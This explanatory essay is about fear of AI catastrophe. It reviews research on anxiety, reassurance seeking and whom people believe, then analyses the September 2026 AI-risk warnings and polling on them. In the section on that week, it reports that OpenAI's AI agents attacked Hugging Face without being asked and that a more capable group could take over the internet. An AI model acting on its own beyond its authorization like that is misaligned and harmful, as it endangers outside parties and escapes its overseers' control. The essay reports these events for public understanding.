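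Zvi also judges avoidance less harshly than Witte's model would suggest. Many people avoid thinking about the subject, and he thinks this loses something but is better than despair or financial ruin. He wouldn't hide the danger from his own children, but he wouldn't tell them that they may not grow up, because that would distress them to no purpose. Dana could do the same with her daughter without lying to her.

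### Whether the terror is a separate problem

Some members of the community argued in 2022 that its constant alarm about AI had become a kind of addiction. On this view, a person's body reacts to AI as it would to an attacker, and the heart races even though nothing the person does in the next few minutes will make any difference. Thinking about doom also helps the person avoid feeling some older pain, but it never relieves that pain, so they think about doom even more. The remedy they proposed was to stop, pay attention to the body, face the underlying pain, and only then decide what to do about AI.

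Supporters of this view say that the arguments for catastrophe may be entirely correct, but they ask people to believe that their terror is about something else. They aim to reduce distress, and people's p(doom) might not change, though someone who had exaggerated the danger out of fear might lower it afterwards.

Some people who fear AI recognise themselves in this description, but it can't be true of all of them. Some think extinction is likely and feel no terror, which suggests that terror isn't what sustains their belief. Others have an anxiety disorder that now focuses on AI and would have focused on climate change ten years earlier. Others are frightened because they think their children may die, and no hidden cause is needed to explain that fear. People can also have good reason to act urgently when a danger isn't minutes away, such as when a flood is expected in a week.

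The diagnosis is also hard to test. If Marc says that he is calm and has good reasons for his estimate, someone convinced of the theory can reply that an addict would say the same. Critics in the community also objected to its all-or-nothing advice. People do useful work while frightened, and "heal first, then act" can become a trap in which someone spends years examining their feelings about AI without doing anything about AI. These objections don't undermine the theory's more modest claims that panic is a poor state for making long-term decisions and that a person can work on the panic without first settling whether the danger is real.

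### Is action the antidote to anxiety?

Volunteers at PauseAI encourage one another by saying that action is the antidote to anxiety. Psychologists give similar advice. Scientific American reported that one psychologist, Alvord, discusses with clients what they can do "instead of sticking your head in the sand", and that Kat Lyons, an animation artist in Los Angeles, found more security and hope through union work. But people who fear human extinction have no equivalent of the studio that a union can bargain with over jobs.

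The magazine compared AI anxiety with climate anxiety, and climate research has come close to testing the advice. Schwartz, Benoit and colleagues (2022), in *Climate change anxiety and mental health*, surveyed 284 American students aged 18 to 35. They measured climate anxiety, symptoms of depression and of general anxiety, and both individual environmental action, such as recycling, and collective action, such as joining a protest or a campaign group.

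Students whose climate anxiety interfered with their thinking and emotions tended to have more symptoms of depression, but this link was weaker among those who took part in collective action. Individual action made no such difference. In an invented example, the most climate-anxious students score 6 points higher on a depression questionnaire than the least anxious among those who took no collective action, but only 2 points higher among activists. Activism would then appear to weaken the effect of anxiety, but activists wouldn't necessarily be less depressed on average, because the calm ones might be more depressed than calm students who took no collective action.

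The survey was also cross-sectional, meaning that students answered it only once. Activism may have protected anxious students from depression, or depression may have left some of them with too little energy for activism. Students with many friends might also be both more likely to join a group and less likely to become depressed. And students exhausted by activism may already have quit, so a survey of current activists would miss them.

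Activism may protect people against depression, but Schwartz and colleagues didn't find the same buffering for symptoms of general anxiety, which action is supposed to cure according to the saying. Fiske's antinuclear activists were likewise less hopeless but no calmer than other people. *How do children cope with global climate change?* (2012), a study of 293 Swedish twelve-year-olds by the psychologist Maria Ojala, found that children who coped by focusing on solving the problem reported more negative feelings in everyday life, while those who found meaning or hope in the situation reported fewer. Her study was also cross-sectional, so unhappy children may have been more driven to look for solutions.

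This evidence suggests that acting with others may ease despair but may leave worry unchanged or increase it. Marc may stop feeling helpless and start dreading his next speech, though he might still be better off. None of these studies included people worried about AI. To find out whether the advice works for them, researchers could invite a random half of a group of worried people to join a local campaign, then compare both halves several months later, including those who dropped out.

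Relief is a bad guide to whether an action did any good. Zvi warned in 2023 that people who take jobs in AI to make it safer usually end up making it more powerful, which he thinks makes matters worse. If he is right, such a person could feel much better while adding to the danger.

### Treatments for worry that won't stop

Some people can't control their worry about AI. Clinicians diagnose generalised anxiety disorder when someone has worried excessively about several things on most days for at least six months, can't control the worrying, and has symptoms such as poor sleep or muscle tension. Someone who worries only about AI may not meet that definition, but the treatments for the disorder are the best tested for uncontrollable worry.

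Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) has the most evidence. The therapist and client examine predictions the client treats as certain, practise putting worry off to a set time, and gradually drop habits such as avoiding the news or checking it every hour. *Psychological treatment of generalized anxiety disorder* (Cuijpers, Sijbrandij and colleagues, 2014) pooled trials, mostly of CBT, and found a large average benefit over control groups (0.84 on a scale similar to Cohen's d). A random treated patient would be better off than a random untreated one about 72 times in 100. However, most of the control groups were on waiting lists, and such comparisons tend to exaggerate a treatment's benefit. Some antidepressants also work better than placebo for generalized anxiety disorder.

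Metacognitive therapy may suit fear of AI better, because it targets people's beliefs about worrying rather than the content of the worry. The main beliefs it targets are that they can't stop worrying and that worrying keeps them safe. In *Metacognitive therapy versus cognitive–behavioural therapy in adults with generalised anxiety disorder*, Nordahl, Borkovec and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 81 patients to metacognitive therapy, CBT or a waiting list. By the end of treatment, 65% of the metacognitive therapy group had recovered, compared with 38% of the CBT group. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the groups were small and one of the researchers had helped develop metacognitive therapy.

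No published trial appears to have tested any of these treatments on fear of AI. The nearest evidence is a pilot trial by Lindhe, Bengtsson and colleagues (2023), in which 60 people distressed about climate change either received eight weeks of online CBT or were put on a waiting list. Those who received the therapy ended with fewer symptoms of depression and stress. This suggests that therapy can help with fear of something real, but with a waiting list as the comparison, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the techniques and how much from getting attention.

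Therapists at Thriveworks recommend challenging negative thoughts, but this can be difficult when the thoughts are about AI. If a client says that AI will certainly kill her daughter by 2030, a therapist can reasonably ask how she could know that. But if she says that the chance of a catastrophe is 15%, the therapist has no good grounds for correcting her, because some people who build these systems give similar figures. Telling her not to worry could also feed a habit of seeking reassurance. The therapist can still ask what she gains from thinking about the 15% at three in the morning, and help her put the thought off until the next day.

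## Why being told not to worry often fails

Doctors reassure patients many times a day, so most research on reassurance comes from medicine and concerns people who fear an illness. Nobody appears to have run comparable trials with people who fear an AI catastrophe.

### Comfort and explanation

A doctor who examines a man with back pain and finds nothing dangerous might be kind to him, notice that he is upset and say there is no need to worry. This is affective reassurance, which works through warmth and comfort. She might also tell him what is probably causing the pain, why it isn't cancer and how long it is likely to last. This is cognitive reassurance, which works through explanation and evidence.

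Coia and Morley argued in 1998 that comforting a patient reduces worry at once, but the relief fades when the pain comes back and the doctor isn't there. An explanation takes longer to give and more effort to follow, but the patient can use it again alone. They also thought that comfort gets in the way of explanation, because a patient who already feels better has little reason to concentrate.

*Cognitive and affective reassurance and patient outcomes in primary care* (Pincus, Holt and colleagues, 2013) reviews studies that recorded what doctors and nurses did in a consultation and then followed the patients. From about 16,000 abstracts, it identified 16 studies that measured both cognitive and affective reassurance. In eight of these, patients who received more explanation (cognitive reassurance) left the consultation more satisfied, less concerned or more confident of coping. Seven studies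 linked explanation to fewer symptoms later, and three linked it to less use of health care, though a few found no benefit.

Comfort was associated with higher satisfaction in three studies, but with lower satisfaction or more concern in two. In three of the better studies, patients who had received more comfort recovered less well or had worse symptoms. One of these studies followed 263 Dutch patients with minor illnesses. Patients whose doctors gave a clear explanation and a good prognosis were less anxious when they left and felt better two weeks later. Those whose doctors listened attentively and acknowledged their suffering felt slightly worse.

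These studies were all observational, so doctors may have offered more comfort to patients who were already doing worse. Two of the three studies that found worse outcomes adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, which makes this explanation less likely, but a doctor can notice distress that a questionnaire misses. Later work is also more favourable to comfort. In *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes*, patients who reported more generic reassurance, of the "don't worry" kind, felt more able to cope afterwards and had slightly less pain three months later. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that explanation helps patients, but only weak evidence that comfort harms them.

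The timing of reassurance may also matter. *Encounters between medical specialists and patients with medically unexplained physical symptoms*, a review, describes a trial by Petrie and colleagues in which some patients with chest pain learned before their test what a normal result would mean. After the test, those who had discussed this with someone scored 42.0 on a measure of reassurance, compared with 39.2 for those who had only read a pamphlet and 35.8 for those who had received neither. The difference remained a month later. But in a later pilot trial, *An intervention to reassure patients about test results*, the discussion had no consistent advantage over the pamphlet. In the discussion group, 53% of patients counted as reassured after one month and 49% after six months, compared with 48% and 58% in the pamphlet group.

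### What a normal test result adds

Doctors often order a test because they expect a normal result to reassure the patient. *Reassurance After Diagnostic Testing With a Low Pretest Probability of Serious Disease* (Rolfe and Burton, 2013) pooled 14 randomised trials with 3,828 patients whose symptoms were unlikely to indicate serious disease. Most had indigestion or back pain. In each trial, one group had a test, such as an X-ray or an endoscopy (a camera passed into the stomach), and the other received ordinary care without it.

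Three of the trials measured whether patients still worried about a serious illness. In the longer term, the odds of worrying were 0.87 times as high in the tested group as in the untested group (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.39). If 50 in 100 untested patients were still worried, about 47 in 100 tested patients would be, with a plausible range of 35 to 58. The tests might have reduced worry by a useful amount, or increased it, and three trials are too few to tell. Two trials of general anxiety also found no clear effect.

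The evidence on symptoms is much firmer. In ten trials, tested patients were about as likely as untested ones to have the same complaint months later (odds ratio 0.99, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.15). Testing may have prevented some visits to the doctor. Results varied widely across the eleven trials that counted visits, but when Rolfe and Burton left out two outliers, tested patients made somewhat fewer visits. Doctors would have to test about 16 people with indigestion, or 26 with back pain, to prevent one further visit.

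The untested patients had also seen a doctor, who may have reassured them in other ways, and many had the test later (between 10% and 66% in the endoscopy trials). The pooled results therefore show how little an early test adds to ordinary care, not that reassurance as a whole is useless. In one back-pain trial, patients were willing to pay for the reassurance of a normal X-ray, though it had no detectable effect on their concern. Rolfe and Burton suggest that patients feel real relief, but that it is gone by the time researchers ask about it weeks later.

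### Doubt, question, relief, doubt

*Responses of consecutive patients to reassurance after gastroscopy* (Lucock, Morley and colleagues, 1997) measured how quickly the relief from reassurance wears off. A doctor at an English hospital examined 50 patients' stomachs and told them that nothing was seriously wrong. The patients rated their worry, and how strongly they believed they were ill, before the examination, just after the reassurance, and then a day, a week, a month and a year later.

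Right after the conversation, 49 of the 50 patients said they felt reassured. Lucock and colleagues had divided them into three groups by health anxiety, the tendency to worry about illness and to read ordinary sensations as signs of it. In the most anxious third, worry about health and belief that they were ill returned to near their earlier levels within 24 hours and stayed there for a year. The other two groups remained less worried for at least a month. The groups were small, and the researchers chose some of the analyses after seeing the results. In one trial that Rolfe and Burton reviewed, however, a brain scan for chronic headache reduced concern about illness more in highly anxious patients than in others.

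Reassurance can ease a patient's fear briefly but also teach him to seek more of it. A doctor who sees the patient leave relieved will naturally think the reassurance worked. Suppose a man with a headache fears a brain tumour and asks his wife whether he looks ill. She says no, and he feels better. An hour later he wonders whether he described the pain properly, so he asks again. The drop in fear after each answer rewards him for asking, and he never finds out what would have happened if he hadn't asked.

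Salkovskis and Warwick (1986), in *Morbid preoccupations, health anxiety and reassurance*, proposed that seeking reassurance keeps health anxiety going. They tested the short- and long-term effects of medical reassurance on two patients, studied separately, and the results were consistent with this proposal. A treatment that cut out reassurance helped quickly, but two patients are too few to show how often it would work.

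The cycle is also common in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have intrusive thoughts and feel driven to do things that relieve them. A woman with OCD may ask her husband five times whether she locked the door. According to *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, his answer also passes some of the responsibility to him, because if a burglar gets in, he said the door was locked. A chatbot will answer the same question at any hour, and ADAA, an American association for anxiety and depression, warns that this can strengthen the cycle.

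*An experimental analysis of hypochondriasis* (2007) tested part of this account by exposing 27 patients with severe health anxiety to something that set off their fears. Researchers let 14 of them respond with their usual safety behaviours, such as checking their bodies, and told the other 13 not to. Over the next hour, anxiety fell in both groups, though more gradually in those told not to. The urge to check faded too. The fear would therefore have passed without checking, but a person who always checks or asks for reassurance has no chance to learn that.

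Olatunji, Etzel and colleagues (2011), in *The effects of safety behaviors on health anxiety*, asked 30 people to carry out a range of safety behaviours, including asking for reassurance, every day for a week, while another 30 only kept track of their normal habits. The first group's health anxiety rose more, apparently because they thought about health more often, but their general anxiety didn't. Because the range of behaviours was so broad, the experiment doesn't show what asking for reassurance does on its own.

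### Why a small probability isn't enough

An answer can be accurate and well explained and still leave the doubt in place. Suppose a woman with a 1% chance of cancer gets a normal result from a test that detects nine cancers in ten and never gives a false alarm. Her chance of cancer is now about 0.1%. If she then takes an equally good test whose errors are unrelated to the first's, another normal result lowers the chance to about 0.01%. No number of these tests would bring it to zero.

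Most people can accept a small chance of something bad, but people with what psychologists call intolerance of uncertainty can't. *Generalization of fear of movement-related pain and avoidance behavior* quotes a definition on which they find the possibility of a bad event "unacceptable, irrespective of the probability of occurrence", so telling them the odds doesn't help. A woman who fears she has cancer wants to know whether she has it. If her doctor tells her the chance is one in ten thousand, she asks how anyone knows that she isn't the one.

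*Seeking certainty about Intolerance of Uncertainty* describes how people who are intolerant of uncertainty tend to look for more and more information or avoid the subject. Someone who fears AI could therefore read every new forecast or refuse to read any. In *From Locus of Control to Fear*, a survey of 1,849 Arabic-speaking adults in July 2023, those who were more distressed by uncertainty also reported more fear of AI and autonomous robots. The participants were mostly young women who had answered an online form. The survey doesn't show whether intolerance of uncertainty caused their fear, and it didn't measure fear of a catastrophe separately. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, says that low tolerance of uncertainty and warnings from prominent experts may both reinforce fears about human survival.

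Not everyone who finds the risk from AI unacceptable is intolerant of uncertainty. A person can reasonably refuse a 15% chance of human extinction, or even a chance of one in a thousand. The sign of intolerance is that a lower probability doesn't make the person feel any better. If Dana's estimate fell from 15% to 0.1% and she slept no better, another argument about AI would be unlikely to help her, and therapies that target worry itself would be a better choice.

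### Where the comparison with illness breaks down

A doctor who says that nothing is seriously wrong is usually right. In the trials that Rolfe and Burton reviewed, at most about 3% of patients had a serious disease such as cancer, and the test found many of those cases. Nobody can give Dana a similar result about the future. Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. A good result on a safety test applies to one AI system, but she is afraid of systems that nobody has built yet.

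An honest explanation of the risk from AI lacks much of what makes an explanation reassuring in medicine. In the Dutch study of minor illness, the doctors' positive communication consisted of ruling out serious disease, explaining the symptoms and predicting a good recovery. *Doctor, please tell me it's nothing serious* reports interviews in which patients who feared a serious disease were reassured when their doctor explained why the complaint wasn't serious and what harmless thing was causing it. An honest explanation of the risk from AI can't rule out the danger and has to include the reasons for concern, so it would leave some people more frightened.

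Doubt that returns after reassurance is sometimes reasonable. Psychologists call reassurance seeking excessive when a person keeps asking for information about safety "despite having already received this information", according to a definition quoted in *When COVID-19 strikes mental health*. A man who asks about the same headache twice in an hour has learned nothing new in between. But AI changes from month to month, so a person who fears it may have good reason to ask again after a company releases a far more capable system. A friend who isn't sure whether the doubt is a symptom or a response to new information can ask what has changed since they last talked about it.

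Cancer in remission is a closer medical parallel, because the danger is real and no doctor can promise that the cancer won't return. Stark, Kiely and colleagues (*Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient*, 2004) recorded the consultations of 95 people who had been treated for breast or testicular cancer. Doctors gave some form of reassurance in 97% of consultations. Patients' anxiety fell immediately afterwards, whatever kind of reassurance they received, but had returned to its original level by the next appointment. Stark and colleagues reported no lasting advantage for explanation over simpler statements, so Pincus and colleagues' findings may not carry over to dangers that can't be ruled out.

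Some doctors offered reassurance, such as "you look well", before the patient had raised any concern. Among the most anxious patients, those who heard more of this became more anxious by the next appointment, while those who heard less became calmer. The doctors didn't say it more often to anxious patients, so the reassurance probably wasn't just a response to visible distress. Still, this was an observational study of many possible links, and the patients filled in the last questionnaire just before seeing a doctor again, when many would have been nervous anyway.

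The finding most likely to apply to fear of AI is that relief can be real and still not last. It held for people with healthy stomachs and for people who had had cancer, so it doesn't seem to depend on whether the danger is imaginary. The cycle of asking for reassurance should also carry over to people who seek certainty about AI, because it depends on what they learn from relief and not on what they fear. The advice to find out what someone is worried about before reassuring them has weaker evidence, but following it has no drawback. The advantage of explanation is the least certain to carry over, and even a good explanation helps little if the listener doesn't trust the person giving it.

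### Three replies

Suppose Dana rings Marc late one evening and asks whether AI is going to kill her daughter. He could say, "I'm so sorry, that's a horrible thing to lie awake with. Come and stay with us this weekend. It'll all be fine." The invitation may get her through the night, and it's a good one whatever happens with AI. His promise that it'll all be fine is the weak part, because Dana knows he puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%.

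Comforting someone who fears AI doesn't require promising that AI will turn out well. Futurism's *AI Anxiety* quotes a therapist named Ryan, who tells clients worried about AI that "this is still anxiety" and that therapists know how to work with anxiety. She is reassuring them about the treatment of their fear, which she is qualified to judge.

Marc could explain instead, "You think there's a 15% chance, so it probably won't happen. And the system in today's news is about as good as you expected, so it's no reason to raise your number." Dana can repeat this to herself when he isn't there, and it is true if he has described her expectations correctly. But if she can't bear any uncertainty, she will think only about the 15%. If she rang because she felt alone, his explanation doesn't address that.

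To do both, Marc would first ask what set it off tonight. Dana says she watched an interview with a researcher who expects the worst. Marc replies, "He was saying the same thing last year, and you'd already taken it into account when you got to 15%. I can't promise you it won't happen, and nobody else can. But I know how frightening it is, and you don't have to sit with it alone. If it comes back tomorrow, ring me and we'll go for a walk, but let's not go through the odds again unless something has changed."

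Marc explains before he comforts her because Coia and Morley may be right that comfort makes people stop listening. Nobody has shown that the order matters. *How are emotional distress and reassurance expressed in medical consultations*, a study of incurable patients with Huntington's disease or prostate cancer, notes that consultations rarely offer explanation or comfort alone.

The walk is a form of support. Researchers distinguish seeking support, which means asking for help in bearing the fear, from seeking reassurance, which means asking whether one is safe. In *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively*, far fewer patients with health anxiety than with OCD said they sought support. Dana may not think to ask for it either, so Marc has to offer it.

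## Whose reassurance is believed

Dana rings Marc because she knows he cares about her, but he knows little more about AI than she does. The head of an AI company knows far more but has a product to sell. People deciding whether to believe a speaker judge whether he knows the subject, says what he thinks and wants what is good for them. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Mayer, Davis and Schoorman called these qualities ability, integrity and benevolence, and argued that a person can have any one without the others.

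In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. They attributed one article, which argued that nuclear-powered submarines were already feasible, to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Over four topics, roughly three times as many students moved towards the article's position when they trusted its source as when they did not. A month later that difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the claims but no longer connected them with the source.

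### Speaking against one's own interest

Listeners can suspect a speaker of two kinds of bias, which Eagly, Wood and Chaiken distinguished in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). A speaker with a reporting bias knows the truth but has a reason not to tell it. A speaker with a knowledge bias is sincere, but his background has given him a one-sided view. In their experiments, a speech in favour of protecting the environment was more persuasive when the speaker had ties to business or was addressing a business audience. Neither fact could explain why he said this, so readers concluded that the evidence had convinced him.

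Even a speaker few people respect can be persuasive when he argues against his own interest. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) had people read the views of a convicted criminal or a prosecutor on how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone that the courts should have less power, but when he argued that they should have more, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor.

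The effect is easy to work out with invented numbers. Suppose a company head would say "AI will turn out well" 95% of the time if it will, and 80% of the time if it won't, because saying so is good for business. Dana should lower her estimate only from 15% to about 13% when she hears him. Suppose a long-standing critic of the companies would say the same thing 60% of the time if it were true, and only 10% of the time if it were false. His saying it should take her to about 3%:

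(0.15 × 0.10) / (0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.60) ≈ 0.03

The example generously assumes that both speakers can tell whether AI will turn out well. Speaking against one's interest is evidence of honesty, but an honest speaker can still be ignorant. If the critic is only guessing, he is about as likely to say AI will turn out well whether or not it will, so his saying it should hardly change Dana's mind.

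### Admitting what could go wrong

People who want to reassure others often worry that admitting any risk or uncertainty will undermine their reassurance. Several experiments have tested this on the general public, but none has tested it on worried audiences or with claims about AI catastrophe.

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure, such as the unemployment rate, with or without some sign of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a vague statement that the true figure might be higher or lower reduced it more. That is mildly encouraging for someone who tells a worried person that the chance of an AI catastrophe is "between 5% and 20%" instead of "nobody really knows". But a range for unemployment comes from sampling error, whereas a range for AI catastrophe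 mostly reflects disagreement between people, which may reduce trust more.

The experiment that comes closest to testing reassurance was about vaccines. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) showed more than 13,000 Danes and Americans descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine that were either vague and reassuring or open about its good or bad features. Descriptions that disclosed bad features made people less willing to be vaccinated but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague descriptions did not make people more willing, and they lowered trust and strengthened belief in conspiracy theories.

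Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) found a similar conflict between trust and persuasion. British participants read a message about vaccines in one study and nuclear power in the other. The message was either persuasive or balanced, with the balanced version giving risks, benefits and the quality of the evidence. People who started out negative or neutral about the subject found the balanced message more trustworthy. When asked to choose, readers of the persuasive message on nuclear power were more likely to vote for new plants, even though they trusted it less. A campaigner who needs one vote may therefore do better with the persuasive message, but Marc will have to talk to Dana about AI again next month, so he has more to lose if she stops trusting him.

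How speakers handle the objections they admit also matters. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of 107 studies, with about 20,000 participants, compared two-sided messages, which raise objections to their own case, with one-sided messages, which ignore them. Two-sided messages that answered the objections were slightly more persuasive. A random reader of one would be more persuaded than a random reader of a one-sided message about 54 times in 100. Two-sided messages that left the objections unanswered were slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages, at about 47 times in 100. In advertising, however, admitting a flaw made the advertiser more credible without reducing sales appeal.

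These effects are small, and the advice to answer objections is harder to follow for AI than for consumer products, because some objections to optimism about AI have no good answer yet. Many worried people know the subject, and someone who pretends to answer those objections will sound dishonest to them.

A speaker who used to share the audience's fear can answer objections by explaining why he once believed them. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019) tested this with a talk by Mark Lynas, an environmentalist who had campaigned against genetically modified crops and later came to support them. The version in which he described his change of mind persuaded people more than one in which he only argued for the crops, apparently because they found his argument stronger and not because they trusted him more. Nobody appears to have run the same test with a former believer in AI catastrophe.

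### One week in September 2026

The September 2026 warnings came from people with very different interests, which shows how hard it is to judge a source in practice.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure of competition, but did not call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

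Coxon is competent to speak about how AI companies train their systems, though he was a fairly junior employee. The evidence for his honesty is that he gave up his equity when he left Anthropic, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. His stock options were two months from vesting, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He gained fame, which some people value more than money, but he could have waited two months and had both.

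Evan Hubinger gave up less by replying the next day with an estimate of more than 10%. He kept his job, and Anthropic evidently tolerated such statements, since he was one of two employees who publicly agreed with Coxon. But he also wrote that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem his own team works on, and people rarely publicize their own team's lack of a plan.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed on September 12 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for AI companies to slow how quickly they make their systems more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and that in July a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He proposed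 that outside evaluators work inside each company, then that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and finally that democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both supported the plan.

Amodei's essay is a two-sided message. He opens with the diseases that AI could cure and his father's death from an illness that became curable a few years later. He also raises an obvious objection, that he did not support the pause people proposed in 2023. He replies that the systems of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, so the extra time would have been wasted.

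It is less clear that Amodei was speaking against his own interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei means what he writes but notes that he is "not worried enough to delay going public", since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Anthropic was also ahead in the race, so a slowdown that bound every company would protect its lead. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would not require companies to sacrifice commercial advantage. Karpf accepts that Amodei is honest and competent, and doubts only that his interests match the public's.

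President Trump offered reassurance on September 11, when he said he had no concerns about extinction, only about losing the AI race, according to SmarterArticles. Two days later he blamed "very negative forces" for raising things he said wouldn't happen, as CP24's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) reported. On September 14 he called an AI takeover a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). That day he also told a technology conference by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

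Trump asked people to trust him but gave no account of why AI would stay under control, so none of this was cognitive reassurance. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) lists what Trump stood to gain from an AI boom, including a rising stock market and a lead over China. A listener who thinks he would have said the same whether or not the danger was real learns nothing about the danger from him. The same applies to Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI runs on. Huang took the president's call on stage and agreed that people were too alarmed.

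Trump's one argument about credibility was to ask, mockingly, when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. If the regulation really could bankrupt them, their call for it is a good reason to believe they are afraid. Karpf's suspicious reading is that the rules would mostly hurt someone else.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Many sceptics think AI companies' warnings are advertising. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls them a "humble brag" because saying a product could wipe out humanity implies that it is powerful, which appeals to investors. He argues that once the head of one company talks about extinction, the others must follow or their systems will look weaker. The companies made no effort to contradict Coxon, which Hamiel takes as a sign that they like the story.

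This theory explains some of what company heads say, but it doesn't fit the events of September well. Coxon denied that his posts were a marketing stunt, and he no longer had a product to market. A salesman might call his product dangerously powerful, but he probably wouldn't say that his firm doesn't know how to control it. Contrary to the theory, share prices slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay, when the prospect of a slowdown threatened demand for chips and data centres. The warnings also predate the companies' interest in them, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

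Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, so successfully that the men themselves now believe it. Journalists then assume that the people who make the technology must know its dangers best. Giving up stock options doesn't answer this charge of knowledge bias, since a sincere believer would give them up too. Hamiel makes the same charge when he notes that Hubinger used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded.

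One answers a charge of knowledge bias by finding people with other backgrounds who reach the same conclusion. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak freely, told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". About half of the published AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, a research group, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5% or more. Ball could fairly reply that they all belong to the same field, but that objection would also disqualify most of the people competent to offer reassurance. Knowing where a belief came from can help Dana decide how far to rely on a speaker's word, but she needs the arguments themselves to judge whether the belief is true.

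### What the POLITICO poll can show

The polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for POLITICO from September 13 to 15, within days of the warnings. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity was "almost certain" to 17% of respondents, significant to 20% and moderate to 26%, a total of 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. His headline overstates the result, since the poll measured belief in the risk rather than fear of it.

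| Answer (%) | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk | 63 | 70 | 60 |
| Pause development | 48 | 58 | 44 |
| Continue development | 31 | 28 | 40 |

About half of the respondents thought that the AI leaders who warned of extinction believed their own warnings, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. The answers on a pause depend more on wording. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that same week that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and POLITICO's question gave people with that view no obvious answer to choose. A month later, 64% said AI was developing too fast in a poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

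A single poll like POLITICO's can show what people thought that week and how groups differed, but not whether the warnings changed anyone's mind. SmarterArticles wrote that the September week "did move the numbers", but confirming that would require an earlier poll with the same question, and the available ones used different questions. In October 2025, 53% of Americans said it was at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, as Android Central reported. In early June 2026, 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Compared with these polls, the September warnings would seem to have raised belief by 10 points or by 36. They may not have raised it at all, since people can more easily agree that there is a "moderate risk" of disaster than that disaster is "likely".

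A control group would have helped less than usual. Public First could have shown Coxon's posts to a random half of its sample, but many people in the other half would already have seen them on the news, so the experiment would have measured the effect of being reminded of them.

We can't tell from the poll whether Trump's reassurance worked either, because he posted about the hoax on the second of the poll's three days. Still, 60% of his voters saw at least a moderate risk, and they were as likely as Harris voters to think destruction almost certain. In the October poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Their disapproval covers jobs, data centres and regulation as well as extinction, but it suggests few people outside his base would accept his word on the subject.

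Some respondents saw a real risk without saying that the leaders warning about it were sincere. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk and only about half thought the leaders sincere, this group must be at least about 13% of respondents.

### Money on both sides

In 2026 the AI industry also spent heavily on American elections, mostly through super PACs, which may raise unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future, which opposes rules that would constrain AI development, had received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Public First Action, which wants safety rules, had received $40 million from Anthropic. (It is not the company that carried out the POLITICO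 poll.)

Little of this money went into changing anyone's mind about AI. Leading the Future gave $20 million to a group that courts Democrats and the same amount to one that courts Republicans. The first praised a candidate in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while the second promoted a "MAGA warrior" in Texas. The groups that Public First Action funds also attacked or supported Trump depending on the audience. The advertisements often didn't mention AI, which suggests that funders on both sides didn't expect the subject to help their candidates much.

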